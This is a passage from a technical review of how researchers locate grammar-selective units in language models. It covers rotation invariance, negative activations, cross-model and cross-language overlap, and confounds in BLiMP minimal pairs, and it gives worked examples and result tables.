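|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, question | 5, 5 | −1, 7 | 5 |
| Plural, statement | 5, −5 | 7, 1 | 5 |
| Singular, question | −5, 5 | −7, −1 | −5 |
| Singular, statement | −5, −5 | 1, −7 | −5 |

The neuron computes the same values in both versions, so the model's predictions don't change. But a search for selective units finds them only in the original version. There, changing the subject from singular to plural raises the first coordinate by 10 and doesn't change the second, so the first is a perfect "plural unit". In the rotated version, the same change raises the coordinates by 6 and 8, and changing a statement to a question shifts them by −8 and 6, so both units respond to both properties.

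Rotating the axes can change the scores of individual units, but it does not change the layer version of the Syntactic Sensitivity Index, because a rotation preserves the angles between difference vectors.

Rotating the feedforward activations would change what the model computes. ReLU, for example, is a nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a layer's weighted sums are 5 and −5, ReLU gives (5, 0). Rotating the sums first gives (7, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (5, −5). The basis of feedforward neurons is therefore privileged, but this does not guarantee that any particular neuron corresponds to a grammatical property.

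The argument about the residual stream also holds in full-sized models. Many recent models rescale the stream before each layer with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation doesn't change that number. *ARO* (2026) explains that applying one rotation to the initial token vectors, every layer and the final output matrix leaves the output exactly the same. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves a similar theorem, so someone could disguise a copied model by rotating it. Engineers also use such rotations. *DFRot* (2024) describes one for LLaMA models that evens out extreme activations so that 4-bit numbers can represent them more accurately.

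### Circuits built from activations and from outputs

If only the feedforward activations have a privileged basis, accounting for a behavior should take fewer of them than of other coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that preserve the model's behavior when every other unit of the same kind is set to its average activation.

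The researchers gave the model beginnings of sentences, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured how strongly it preferred "have" to "has". To estimate each unit's contribution, they moved its activation in small steps from its value on a singular version of the sentence to its value on the plural one, and added up the effect on this preference. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to choose the units with the largest contributions and 40 other pairs to test them.

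Circuits built from feedforward activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from feedforward outputs, even though there were more activations to choose from. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 feedforward neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. The difference in circuit size was about as large in Gemma-2-2B, and the pattern was the same in Gemma-2-9B.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference. The column of W₂ that a neuron adds to the output usually has non-zero entries in nearly all 4,096 coordinates, so preserving one neuron's effect can require many output coordinates.

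Another of their comparisons supports this explanation. They rewrote the same outputs with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that expresses a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Circuits built from those directions were also small. So the outputs contain the information in a compact form, but their individual coordinates describe it poorly. The size of the gap is less certain, because a better method for estimating contributions also improved the results for the outputs.

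### Is the residual stream partly privileged?

The rotation argument shows that a model could work equally well with any axes for its residual stream, but training may still favor some of them. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated a known pattern in large transformers, where a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would normally spread over many coordinates, and none would stand out. But in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values.

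They also measured kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. If the axes were arbitrary, a vector's coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured values were far higher, and a random rotation brought them down to almost exactly 3.

To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues first made the normalization step independent of the axes, but the extreme values remained. Then they rotated the weights of the trained model. This changed its loss, a measure of prediction error, much less than changing the random seed for training does, so the model did not need its original axes. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the training algorithm. Adam scales the update of every weight separately, so it treats the existing axes differently from other directions. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports a later experiment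 that supports this, in which a model with 12 million parameters developed no privileged basis when trained with plain gradient descent instead. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) names another possible source, the learned factors by which many normalization steps multiply each coordinate.

Extreme values don't show that a coordinate means anything. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether coordinates are meaningful in 12 models. For one BLiMP set from each of the 12 categories, they found the coordinate that correlated best with whether a sentence was acceptable, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated the procedure after rotating the coordinates by increasing amounts. They also matched coordinates with those of other language models and with brain activity in people reading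 sentences.

The original coordinates did better than randomly rotated ones in all three comparisons, but worse than the best rotation the researchers could find. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". The advantage over random rotation was small. The average correlation with the best-matching coordinate of another model was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation.

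Other evidence suggests that the axes are close to arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed only in their random seed. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed completely on another, but worked well after a single rotation of the activations. The rotations looked random. The result is compatible with the findings of de Varda and colleagues, because a slight preference for certain axes would be hard to see in a rotation of 512 dimensions.

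A residual-stream coordinate that scores as grammar-selective may be little more selective than an arbitrary mixture of coordinates. Researchers can check this by applying a random rotation to the activations and scoring them again. If nearly as many of the rotated coordinates are selective, with equally high scores, then the original coordinates are not especially selective. Kryvosheieva and colleagues list their reliance on the original coordinates as a limitation of their study.

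### Information in negative values

A score can also miss information by ignoring the sign of an activation. In older networks that used ReLU, activations were never negative, so it made sense to treat a neuron as either off or active to some degree. GPT-2 uses GELU and Llama uses SiLU, which are smoother functions that return small negative numbers for negative inputs. For example, SiLU turns −1 into −0.27.

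In a gated model, the final activation can be large and negative, and its sign can differ from that of the pre-activation, the input to the nonlinear function. If the pre-activation, which is the first weighted sum, is 3, SiLU turns it into 2.86, and multiplying by a second sum of −2 gives an activation of −5.7. If the first sum is −1 and the second is −10, the activation is 2.7.

Some neurons carry grammatical information in their negative activations. Arora and colleagues found one in layer 19 of Llama that activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they". It activates positively, but less consistently, on plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "to be able to". Anyone who looked only at the highest activations would miss its response to the English subjects. Taking absolute values would preserve the strength of that response but lose its sign.

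Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use negative pre-activations for grammar. They ran ordinary text through each model and selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activation distributions were furthest from a bell curve, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. They didn't use a grammar score to select them. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. They then set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero and left the positive ones unchanged.

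One control did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. A second control tested whether any serious damage to a model also harms its grammar. It altered the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, using enough of them to raise perplexity as much as the main intervention did. This required altering 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen3.

The table shows accuracy in percent. TSE is a set of about 350,000 minimal pairs that test subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items. The last row for each model is the average of eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, calculated from the individual scores.

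| Model | Test | Unaltered | Top 1% | Same perplexity | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
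| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, altering the top 1% of neurons reduced accuracy on TSE almost to the 50% expected from guessing, while the control with the same perplexity slightly improved it. The control did more harm on the other tests. Kong and colleagues conclude that the negative pre-activations of these neurons matter especially for grammar.

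The effect on BLiMP is much weaker. In Llama, the intervention lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on BLiMP and 3.9 points on the non-grammatical tests, so by this measure it did not harm grammar more than other abilities. In Qwen3, both scores fell by about two points, and the control was almost as harmful. The result is clearest in Mistral, which lost 5.4 points on BLiMP and only about one on the other tests.

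Within BLiMP, the intervention did the most harm in Llama's early layers, especially to subject–verb agreement and ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies). Predictions also became worse, especially for determiners, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. One neuron in Pythia-1.4B suggests how negative values could help with such words. Its pre-activations differ greatly between similar inputs, for instance at "for" and at "the". In eight of the ten pairs of tokens that it separated most, both pre-activations were negative. GELU preserves part of this difference, since it turns −0.7 into −0.17 but −3 into almost 0. Setting negative pre-activations to zero removes it.

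In a further experiment, Kong and colleagues replaced negative SiLU outputs with their absolute values in the top 2% of neurons in each layer, which raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. Some of the extra damage is to be expected, because reversing a value's sign changes it by twice as much as setting it to zero. Still, the model clearly depends on the sign of SiLU's output, which is lost in scores that use absolute values.

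The study selected neurons by the shape of their distributions, so it does not show that a score based on minimal pairs would select the same ones. It also does not show that the signs of the residual-stream coordinates scored by Kryvosheieva and colleagues carry grammatical information. One could test that by repeating their search without taking absolute values and comparing the selected units.

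## What patterns do the scores find, and do they repeat?

Researchers who use selectivity scores find largely the same units when they change the test sentences, and some of the same units for related rules and related languages. The overlap almost disappears when they retrain a model from different random weights, but this is weak evidence that the models differ, because a unit's number in one model doesn't correspond to the same number in another. Patterns across whole layers are more stable, although studies disagree about which layers respond most to grammar.

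### Training, model size and data

Duan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small models from scratch to track their layer-level index, the SSI, over time. They saved copies at doubling intervals, up to 2,048 million tokens. The index stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens and then rose gradually. On average, it rose by 0.0208 from the untrained to the final models. This rise is statistically clear but small for a difference between two average cosine similarities, each of which can range from −1 to 1.

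The index was modestly correlated with accuracy on minimal pairs. In GPT-2, when a checkpoint's index was one standard deviation further from its final value, its accuracy tended to be 0.15 standard deviations further from its final value. The figure for Pythia-160M was 0.14.

The index and accuracy both grow during training, so they could be correlated even if they were unrelated. Suppose that at four checkpoints the index is 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, while accuracy is 50%, 55%, 65% and 80%. The correlation between them is 0.80. But the index rises by 0.02, 0.01 and 0 between checkpoints, while accuracy rises by 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, so the correlation between their changes is −1.

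The analysis does little to rule out this explanation. The statistical model allowed for differences between layers, phenomena and seeds, but not for the amount of training. Both distances are also zero by definition at the last of the 12 checkpoints. And since a language model has one accuracy per phenomenon but 12 layers, each accuracy value enters the analysis 12 times, which probably exaggerates the statistical significance. It would be better to test whether accuracy on a phenomenon jumps in the same interval as its index.

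Duan and colleagues also propose that models have a "critical period" for grammar, like the early years when children learn language most easily. They compared two GPT-2 models with different random seeds and write that the models' indices differed early in training but converged after about 16 million tokens. But the normalized difference between the models averaged −0.02 up to 16 million tokens and 0.19 afterwards, which they describe in the appendix as greater divergence later in training.

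The early figure is odd because an absolute difference cannot be negative. The minus sign presumably comes from the normalization, which divides the difference by the two models' average index. That average is close to zero early in training and can be negative, so the ratio means little at that stage. In any case, a critical period in the human sense is a window after which learning becomes harder, so researchers would have to withhold grammatical text from a model until late in training to test for one.

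In Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the index rose steadily with size. For subject–verb agreement, it was nearly flat across the layers of the small models but peaked sharply in the middle-to-upper layers of the larger ones.

The effect of more training data is less clear. A GPT-2 model trained on 13 GB of text had a higher index for determiner–noun agreement than one trained on 7 GB, but a lower one for irregular forms such as "went". The larger corpus came from Wikipedia and the smaller one from United Nations documents, news and web pages, so they differed in content as well as size. Only one model was trained on the larger corpus, so chance differences between training runs could also matter.

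### Which layers respond to grammar?

In Duan and colleagues' GPT-2 models, the index rose first for ellipsis, mostly in the lower layers. It rose steeply in the middle layers for argument structure, which concerns the objects and other phrases a verb allows. The index for determiner–noun agreement rose more slowly and peaked in the upper layers.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a partly similar pattern when they searched the outputs of the attention and feedforward modules in seven other models. Units for ellipsis were mostly in the first layers, and units for determiner–noun and subject–verb agreement were mostly in the last. But units for argument structure were split between the first and last layers, and few units for any phenomenon were in the middle layers.

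Units for different phenomena were also found in different types of module. Agreement units were mainly in the feedforward outputs, while units for negative polarity items, filler–gap dependencies and binding (the rules for what a pronoun can refer to) were mainly in the attention outputs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that feedforward layers handle relations between nearby words and attention handles relations between distant ones. Their suggestion fits the way attention moves information between positions, but the location of the selected units is only indirect evidence for it.

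In Qwen3, *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* reports early peaks for syntax and morphology (the forms of words), and middle-to-late peaks for phenomena that also involve meaning. BLiMP classifies agreement as morphology, so this puts agreement near the start of the model, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues found it near the end. The workshop paper's scoring formula, which is unpublished, could explain the difference. If the score is the plain correlation between activations on the two halves of each pair, high values in early layers need not reflect grammar, because the last token is usually the same full stop in both sentences and little information about the words that differ can have reached it by then.

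*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) used the t-test localiser on small 12-layer bilingual models and found the most units in layers 5 to 7. The peak moved to layers 10 and 11 when a translation of the grammatical sentence came before each test sentence. The grammatical rule and the model were the same in both conditions, so the layer profile depends partly on what comes before the sentence.

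The layer where selective units appear also depends on which token is scored. A unit at the last token can respond to the verb only after attention has carried information about the verb there, so the model may have computed in an earlier layer whether the verb is correct.

### Do the same units respond to new sentences?

Within one model, the scores select mostly the same units from different parts of the data. In the split-half test by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the overlap was 63% to 95%, compared with about 1% for random selections and for selections with shuffled labels. When the researchers divided each set into five parts of 200 pairs and counted only the units selected in all five, the overlap was somewhat lower but still high, whereas five random selections would have almost no units in common.

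Both groups of sentences in the shuffled-label control are grammatical, so the control does not rule out units that respond to some difference in wording between the two sentences of every pair.

The selections could also depend on BLiMP's templates, since both halves of a set follow the same ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search on three other English collections of minimal pairs, which differ from BLiMP in sentence length and in how they were built. All three test subject–verb agreement, and one also tests filler–gap dependencies. The units found with these collections overlapped with those from BLiMP significantly more than random units would, so the selections do not depend entirely on BLiMP's templates.

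One of these collections had only 40 pairs. Units selected from its two halves overlapped less with each other than with units selected from BLiMP. A low overlap can therefore result from having too few sentences rather than from the model using different units to process them.

### Do related rules share units?

A category such as subject–verb agreement contains several BLiMP sets, each with its own version of the rule. If a model handles the whole category in the same way, the units selected for these sets should overlap. The table shows the average overlap between sets, as a percentage of the selected units. Random selections would share 1%.

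| Category | With sets in the same category | With sets in other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | 68.9 | 10.1 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Anaphor agreement | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsis | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| Control and raising | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Argument structure | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Island effects | 4.9 | 2.3 |
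| Binding | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Quantifiers | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Irregular forms | 4.3 | 5.7 |

The three kinds of agreement share more units with one another than with other categories. Sets from different agreement categories overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and everything else. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside the models. Part of the shared response may not be grammatical, though, since agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that respond when a noun or verb is simply swapped for another.

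Similar wording probably accounts for some of the overlap within categories. The highest overlap between any two sets, 86%, was for two versions of determiner–noun agreement. The ungrammatical sentence has the wrong noun in one version and the wrong determiner in the other, but the sentences are otherwise alike. Anaphor agreement, ellipsis and irregular forms have only two sets each, so each of their within-category averages comes from a single comparison.

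Except for grammatical agreement, linguists' categories correspond only loosely to groups of units. Sets that test quantifiers, such as "every" and "no", share fewer units with each other on average than with sets that test unrelated rules. Zhou and colleagues compared the whole activation differences of minimal pairs in over 100 models and reached a compatible conclusion. The similarities matched fine-grained grammatical categories well but broad ones only weakly.

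No unit in any of the seven models was in the top 1% for all 67 sets, so the search found no general grammar unit. But nearly all the averages in the table are well above 1%, including those between unrelated categories, so the rules do not have entirely separate sets of units either.

### Do the same units respond in other languages?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search in Russian and Chinese with Gemma, which supports both languages. The units they found were again stable across sentences. The average split-half overlap was 66% for Russian and 82% for Chinese, compared with 83% for English in the same model.

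In Russian, verbs agree with their subjects and adjectives agree with their nouns. Chinese has less agreement, but it requires a word called a classifier, which must suit the noun, between a numeral and a noun. Written Chinese also distinguishes "he" from "she", and its pronouns have plural forms. The table shows the average percentage overlap between units for each kind of agreement and units for other phenomena.

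| Kind of agreement | Same kind | Other agreement, same language | Non-agreement, same language | English agreement | English non-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian: anaphor | 45.9 | 26.3 | 16.6 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Russian: noun phrase | 39.3 | 26.3 | 19.2 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| Russian: floating quantifier | 25.1 | 24.3 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Russian: subject–predicate | 21.4 | 22.3 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
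| Chinese: anaphor number | 31.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Chinese: classifier–noun | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Chinese: anaphor gender | 8.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The Russian results support the idea that different kinds of agreement share a group of units. Russian agreement types share more units with each other than with other rules, and about 10% of their units also respond to agreement in English, roughly twice the overlap with other English rules. But the gap between agreement and other rules is smaller within Russian than within English, because Russian agreement also shares many units with rules that don't involve agreement.

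Kryvosheieva and colleagues write that different types of agreement share units in Chinese too, but their figures hardly support this. The overlaps between different types of Chinese agreement are 0.5% to 2.5%, close to the 1% expected by chance. Units for the two types of Chinese anaphor agreement overlap with the units for English agreement no more than random units would. Only the units for classifier–noun agreement overlap noticeably with the English ones, even though English has no comparable system of classifiers.

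The researchers also compared 90 languages using minimal pairs for subject–verb number agreement. The overlap in Gemma's units ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to none for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. For the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, they calculated how similar each pair's grammars were. Languages with more similar grammars shared more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs.

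Each language appears in more than 50 of the 1,586 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the correlation is much less certain than its reported p-value of about 10⁻⁸³ implies. Languages with similar grammars, such as the Slavic languages Czech and Serbo-Croatian, also tend to have similar words and endings. A unit that responds to a familiar ending could therefore produce the same pattern without representing anything as general as agreement. Comparing languages with similar grammars but unrelated vocabularies would help separate these explanations.

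### Do the same units appear when the model is retrained?

Duan and colleagues found that layer profiles were nearly the same in GPT-2 models with different random seeds. The models' average indices for each layer correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.66 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. But the most selective units in two GPT-2 models overlapped by only 1.49%. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models reach similar grammatical ability through "distinct internal circuits".

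This conclusion does not follow, because a unit's number has no meaning outside its own model. Suppose we swap the rows of neurons 1 and 2 in a feedforward layer's W₁, their constants in b₁ and their columns in W₂. The layer's output stays the same, because the layer applies the same nonlinear function to every neuron and adds up the same contributions in a different order. A rotation, however, would change what the layer computes. The number of possible orders for the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small has over 9,000 digits. Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream also leaves the model's output unchanged, as long as every layer uses the same new order.

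The random starting weights determine the order of a model's units. Two models could therefore have equivalent grammar units and still show no more overlap than chance when researchers compare the units by their index numbers.

Even as a comparison of numbers, the 1.49% overlap is puzzling because it is lower than chance would produce. Duan and colleagues selected an average of 467 of GPT-2's 9,216 units, or 5.1%. Two random selections of that size would share about 5.1% of their units, or 24, whereas 1.49% of 467 is only 7. The overlap expected by chance would be even larger if the selected units were concentrated in the same layers of both models, reaching about 20% if they were all in the same three layers.

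The paper doesn't define the percentage, so the figure is not evidence for or against equivalent units in the two models. If it is a share of all 9,216 units, the two models have 137 selected units in common, far more than chance would produce. If the compared sets were smaller than 467 units, the overlap expected by chance would be lower.

Comparing units by number makes more sense when models start from the same random weights, because a unit may then keep some of its initial properties during training. The models in the bilingual study by Issam and colleagues appear to have started this way, since the study used untrained models with identical seeds to estimate how much overlap the starting weights produce by themselves. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages. Some models saw both languages from the start, while others saw only the other language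 for the first quarter, half or three quarters of training. The researchers then selected units for English grammar in each model and counted how many each pair of models shared.

When models were trained on both languages from the start, the number of units two models shared was unrelated to how similar their non-English languages were. When English came later, models whose first languages had similar grammars shared slightly more English units. The partial correlation between grammatical distance and shared units was between −0.23 and −0.26, compared with −0.01 in control models trained only on English. A model's first language thus seems to slightly influence which units later respond to English grammar. The evidence is modest, since all 105 comparisons come from 15 models at each stage.

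### Matching units by their activity

A better way to compare separately trained models is to ignore unit numbers and look for units that are active on the same text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using feedforward neurons from five models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and calculated the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others. Each neuron has one value per token, so this correlation is well defined, unlike the "average Pearson correlation" of a single neuron's response differences.

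With so many candidates, every neuron will have a fairly good match by luck. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the best match among randomly rotated versions of the other models' layers. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation with real neurons exceeded its average best correlation with rotated ones by more than 0.5. A neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 would qualify.

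In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) met this standard. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to words that begin with a particular letter, one to a comma in the previous token, and another to medical text. A neuron's best match in the other model also tended to be at a similar depth, which is consistent with the stable layer profiles in Duan and colleagues' work.

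The share of neurons that count as universal, meaning they have a counterpart in another model, depends heavily on the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five GPT-2 small models at several points in training. Three quarters of the way through, 5.7% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.5, 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. The share at 0.5 had risen from 4.7% a quarter of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

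*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to much larger models, with up to about 30 billion parameters. It matches feedforward neurons across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, counting two neurons as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 7 to 15 times as many matches, so its share of matched neurons is 14% to 31% of the smaller model's share.

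This rule has no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak. However, untrained models produced few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. The matched neurons were also more selective in larger models, meaning that each one's output vector favored fewer tokens. The other neurons showed little selectivity at any size. In larger models, more of the matched neurons responded to specialized text such as code and mathematics.

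These findings concern feedforward neurons and may not carry over to the residual-stream coordinates that many grammar studies score. *SharedSAE* (2026) matched such coordinates across models by their highest correlation and found a median correlation of only 0.14, so many coordinates may have no counterpart in other models.

None of these studies tested whether grammar-selective neurons in particular have counterparts in other models. To test this, researchers could use a score to select feedforward neurons for subject–verb agreement in one model, match each to the neuron in a second model with the most similar activity on ordinary text, and check what share of the matches the same score also selects. If that share were well above the share for randomly chosen neurons, separately trained models would have similar agreement neurons with different index numbers.

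## Do the selected neurons respond to the rule, the violation or the wording?

Comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences favors neurons that respond to whether a sentence breaks a rule. It can miss neurons that carry the information a model needs to follow the rule, such as whether the subject is plural. It can also select neurons that respond only to wording, because the two sentences in a pair may also differ in a particular word, length or punctuation.

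### How a plural detector scores zero

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when the verb is plural and 0 when it is singular. Its activation is 0 for "The author laughs" and 1 for "\*The author laugh", so its response difference is −1. For "The authors laugh" and "\*The authors laughs", the difference is +1. If half the subjects in a set are singular and half are plural, the neuron's average response difference is zero, even though its activation perfectly distinguishes plural verbs from singular ones.

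The table compares this neuron with four other invented ones. The last column gives the contribution score A for a set with two pairs of each kind.

| Activation is 1 when | The author laughs / \*laugh | The authors laugh / \*laughs | Average difference | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the verb is plural | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| the subject is plural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| subject and verb match | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
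| subject and verb clash | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| a plural subject has a singular verb | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.17 |

The plural-verb detector gets a negative score, which ranks it as less consistent than a neuron that never responds. The plural-subject detector scores exactly zero because both sentences of a pair have the same subject. The neurons that respond to a match or a clash between subject and verb score highest.

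This holds for any neuron whose response depends only on the number of the subject and the verb. Let s be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let v be the same for the verb. The response then has the form

a + bs + cv + dsv

Here b measures sensitivity to the subject's number, c sensitivity to the verb's number, and d sensitivity to whether the two match, because sv is 1 if they match and −1 if they clash. The grammatical sentence has v = s and the ungrammatical one has v = −s, so the response difference is

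(a + bs + cs + d) − (a + bs − cs − d) = 2cs + 2d

Sensitivity to the subject's number cancels within every pair, and sensitivity to the verb's number cancels on average if singular and plural subjects are equally common, which leaves only 2d.

This contrast removes the information a language model needs to choose the right verb. At "author", the model estimates how likely "laughs" and "laugh" are to come next, so it must already have encoded that the subject is singular. A neuron that detects a clash at the verb becomes active too late to affect that choice, although it may affect later predictions. Arora and colleagues found a Llama neuron for plural subjects by tracing which units affect the choice of verb. The contrast can miss neurons of this kind.

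Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations. Their localiser favors units that are more active on grammatical sentences, so it would select only one of the five invented neurons, the one that is active when subject and verb match.

Researchers can look for units that carry grammatical number by comparing two grammatical texts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adapts BLiMP's agreement sentences into pairs of beginnings such as "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias". Neither breaks a rule, and both stop before the main verb. A plural-subject detector's output differs by 1 between the two beginnings in every pair, while a clash detector responds to neither. A difference at the first word could simply reflect "these" or "this", but a difference at "Borgias", which is the same in both, has to come from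 information that attention has carried forward.

### Does BLiMP balance singular and plural?

A plural-verb detector cancels out only if singular and plural subjects are equally common. Warstadt and colleagues do not report how common each is in BLiMP's agreement sets. They did vary which word changes, but that does not by itself make singular and plural subjects equally common. Four of the six subject–verb sets change the verb, as in "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald" and "\*Jeffrey haven't criticized Donald". The other two change the subject, as in "The dress crumples" and "\*The dresses crumples".

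Singular subjects may outnumber plural ones, at least in sets with names as subjects. A name like "Jeffrey" is always singular, so a script that chooses among names and both singular and plural nouns will tend to produce more singular subjects. The data are public, so researchers can count the subjects before they score any units.

Even a modest imbalance can make a number detector look sensitive to grammar. If 600 of 1,000 pairs have plural subjects, the plural-verb detector's average response difference is 0.2. Because there are so many pairs, its paired t-statistic is about 6.5, far above what chance would produce. Its contribution score is only about 0.04, compared with 1 for the match detector, but that score depends on the size of a neuron's activations. If the plural-verb detector's activations were five times as large, the two neurons would score almost the same.

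*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), the multilingual collection that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used to compare languages, handles this more carefully. It groups its agreement pairs by the direction of the change, such as singular to plural, and then balances the groups, which reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321.

Balancing keeps number detectors from being mistaken for violation detectors, but it also makes the score miss them. Scoring singular and plural subjects separately would reveal both kinds. The average of the two mean differences measures the response to a match or clash, and half the gap between them measures the response to the verb's number. The plural-verb detector, with differences of −1 and +1, has an average of 0 and a half-gap of 1, while the match detector has an average of 1 and a half-gap of 0.

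An imbalance between singular and plural subjects can also distort the accuracy figures that researchers compare with correlation scores. *Language acquisition* (2023) found that models early in training were biased towards plural verbs. Accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply and then dropped, while accuracy on singular verbs dropped and then rose. If 60% of the subjects in a test set were plural, a model that always preferred the plural verb would score 60% without learning anything about agreement.

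### What else changes within a pair?

In a balanced agreement set, "laugh" is the right word as often as the wrong one, so the responses of a unit that detects only that word cancel out. In many other sets, the same word appears in every ungrammatical sentence and in none of the grammatical ones. One set for negative polarity items contrasts "Even these trucks have often slowed" with "\*Even these trucks have ever slowed". A unit that responds to "ever" in any context will separate all 1,000 pairs. Researchers can check for this with another BLiMP set, in which "ever" appears in both sentences, as in "Those banks had not ever lied" and "\*Those banks had really ever lied".

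Two of the filler–gap sets provide a similar check because they reverse the roles of "who" and "that":

- In the first, "that" is correct, as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad", and "who" makes the sentence ungrammatical.
- In the second, "who" is correct, as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like", and "that" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

A unit that responds to "who" has a negative response difference on the first set and a positive one on the second, whereas a unit that tracks the rule has differences of the same sign on both. The models Warstadt and colleagues tested did well on the first set and poorly on the second. GPT-2 scored 97% and 56%, as one would expect from a model that mostly just assigns higher probability to "that".

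Some sets avoid the problem by using the same words in both sentences, as in "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?" and "\*Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" Warstadt and colleagues mark these sets as "lexically identical" in the BLiMP data files. A unit that responds to individual words regardless of context shows no average difference in response between the two sentences, but a unit that responds to word order may.

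Word frequency can have the same effect as word identity. "Laugh" has more uses than "laughs" because it is also an infinitive and a noun, but this difference cancels in a balanced agreement set. A frequency difference remains in pairs like "Edward hid the cats" and "\*Edward hidden the cats" if the wrong form is usually the rarer one. A few pairs also differ in more than the intended property. For example, "This goose isn't bothering Edward" and "\*This goose weren't bothering Edward" differ in tense as well as number.

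BLiMP's sentences follow templates, so units can respond to a simpler rule than the intended one. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* points out that the verb directly follows the subject in four of the six subject–verb agreement sets, so knowing which words commonly occur together may be enough to pick the grammatical sentence. To test this, the researchers trained simple models that predict each word, or its part of speech, from the previous four. On about a third of BLiMP's sets, at least one of these models beat a small transformer trained on the same child-directed speech.

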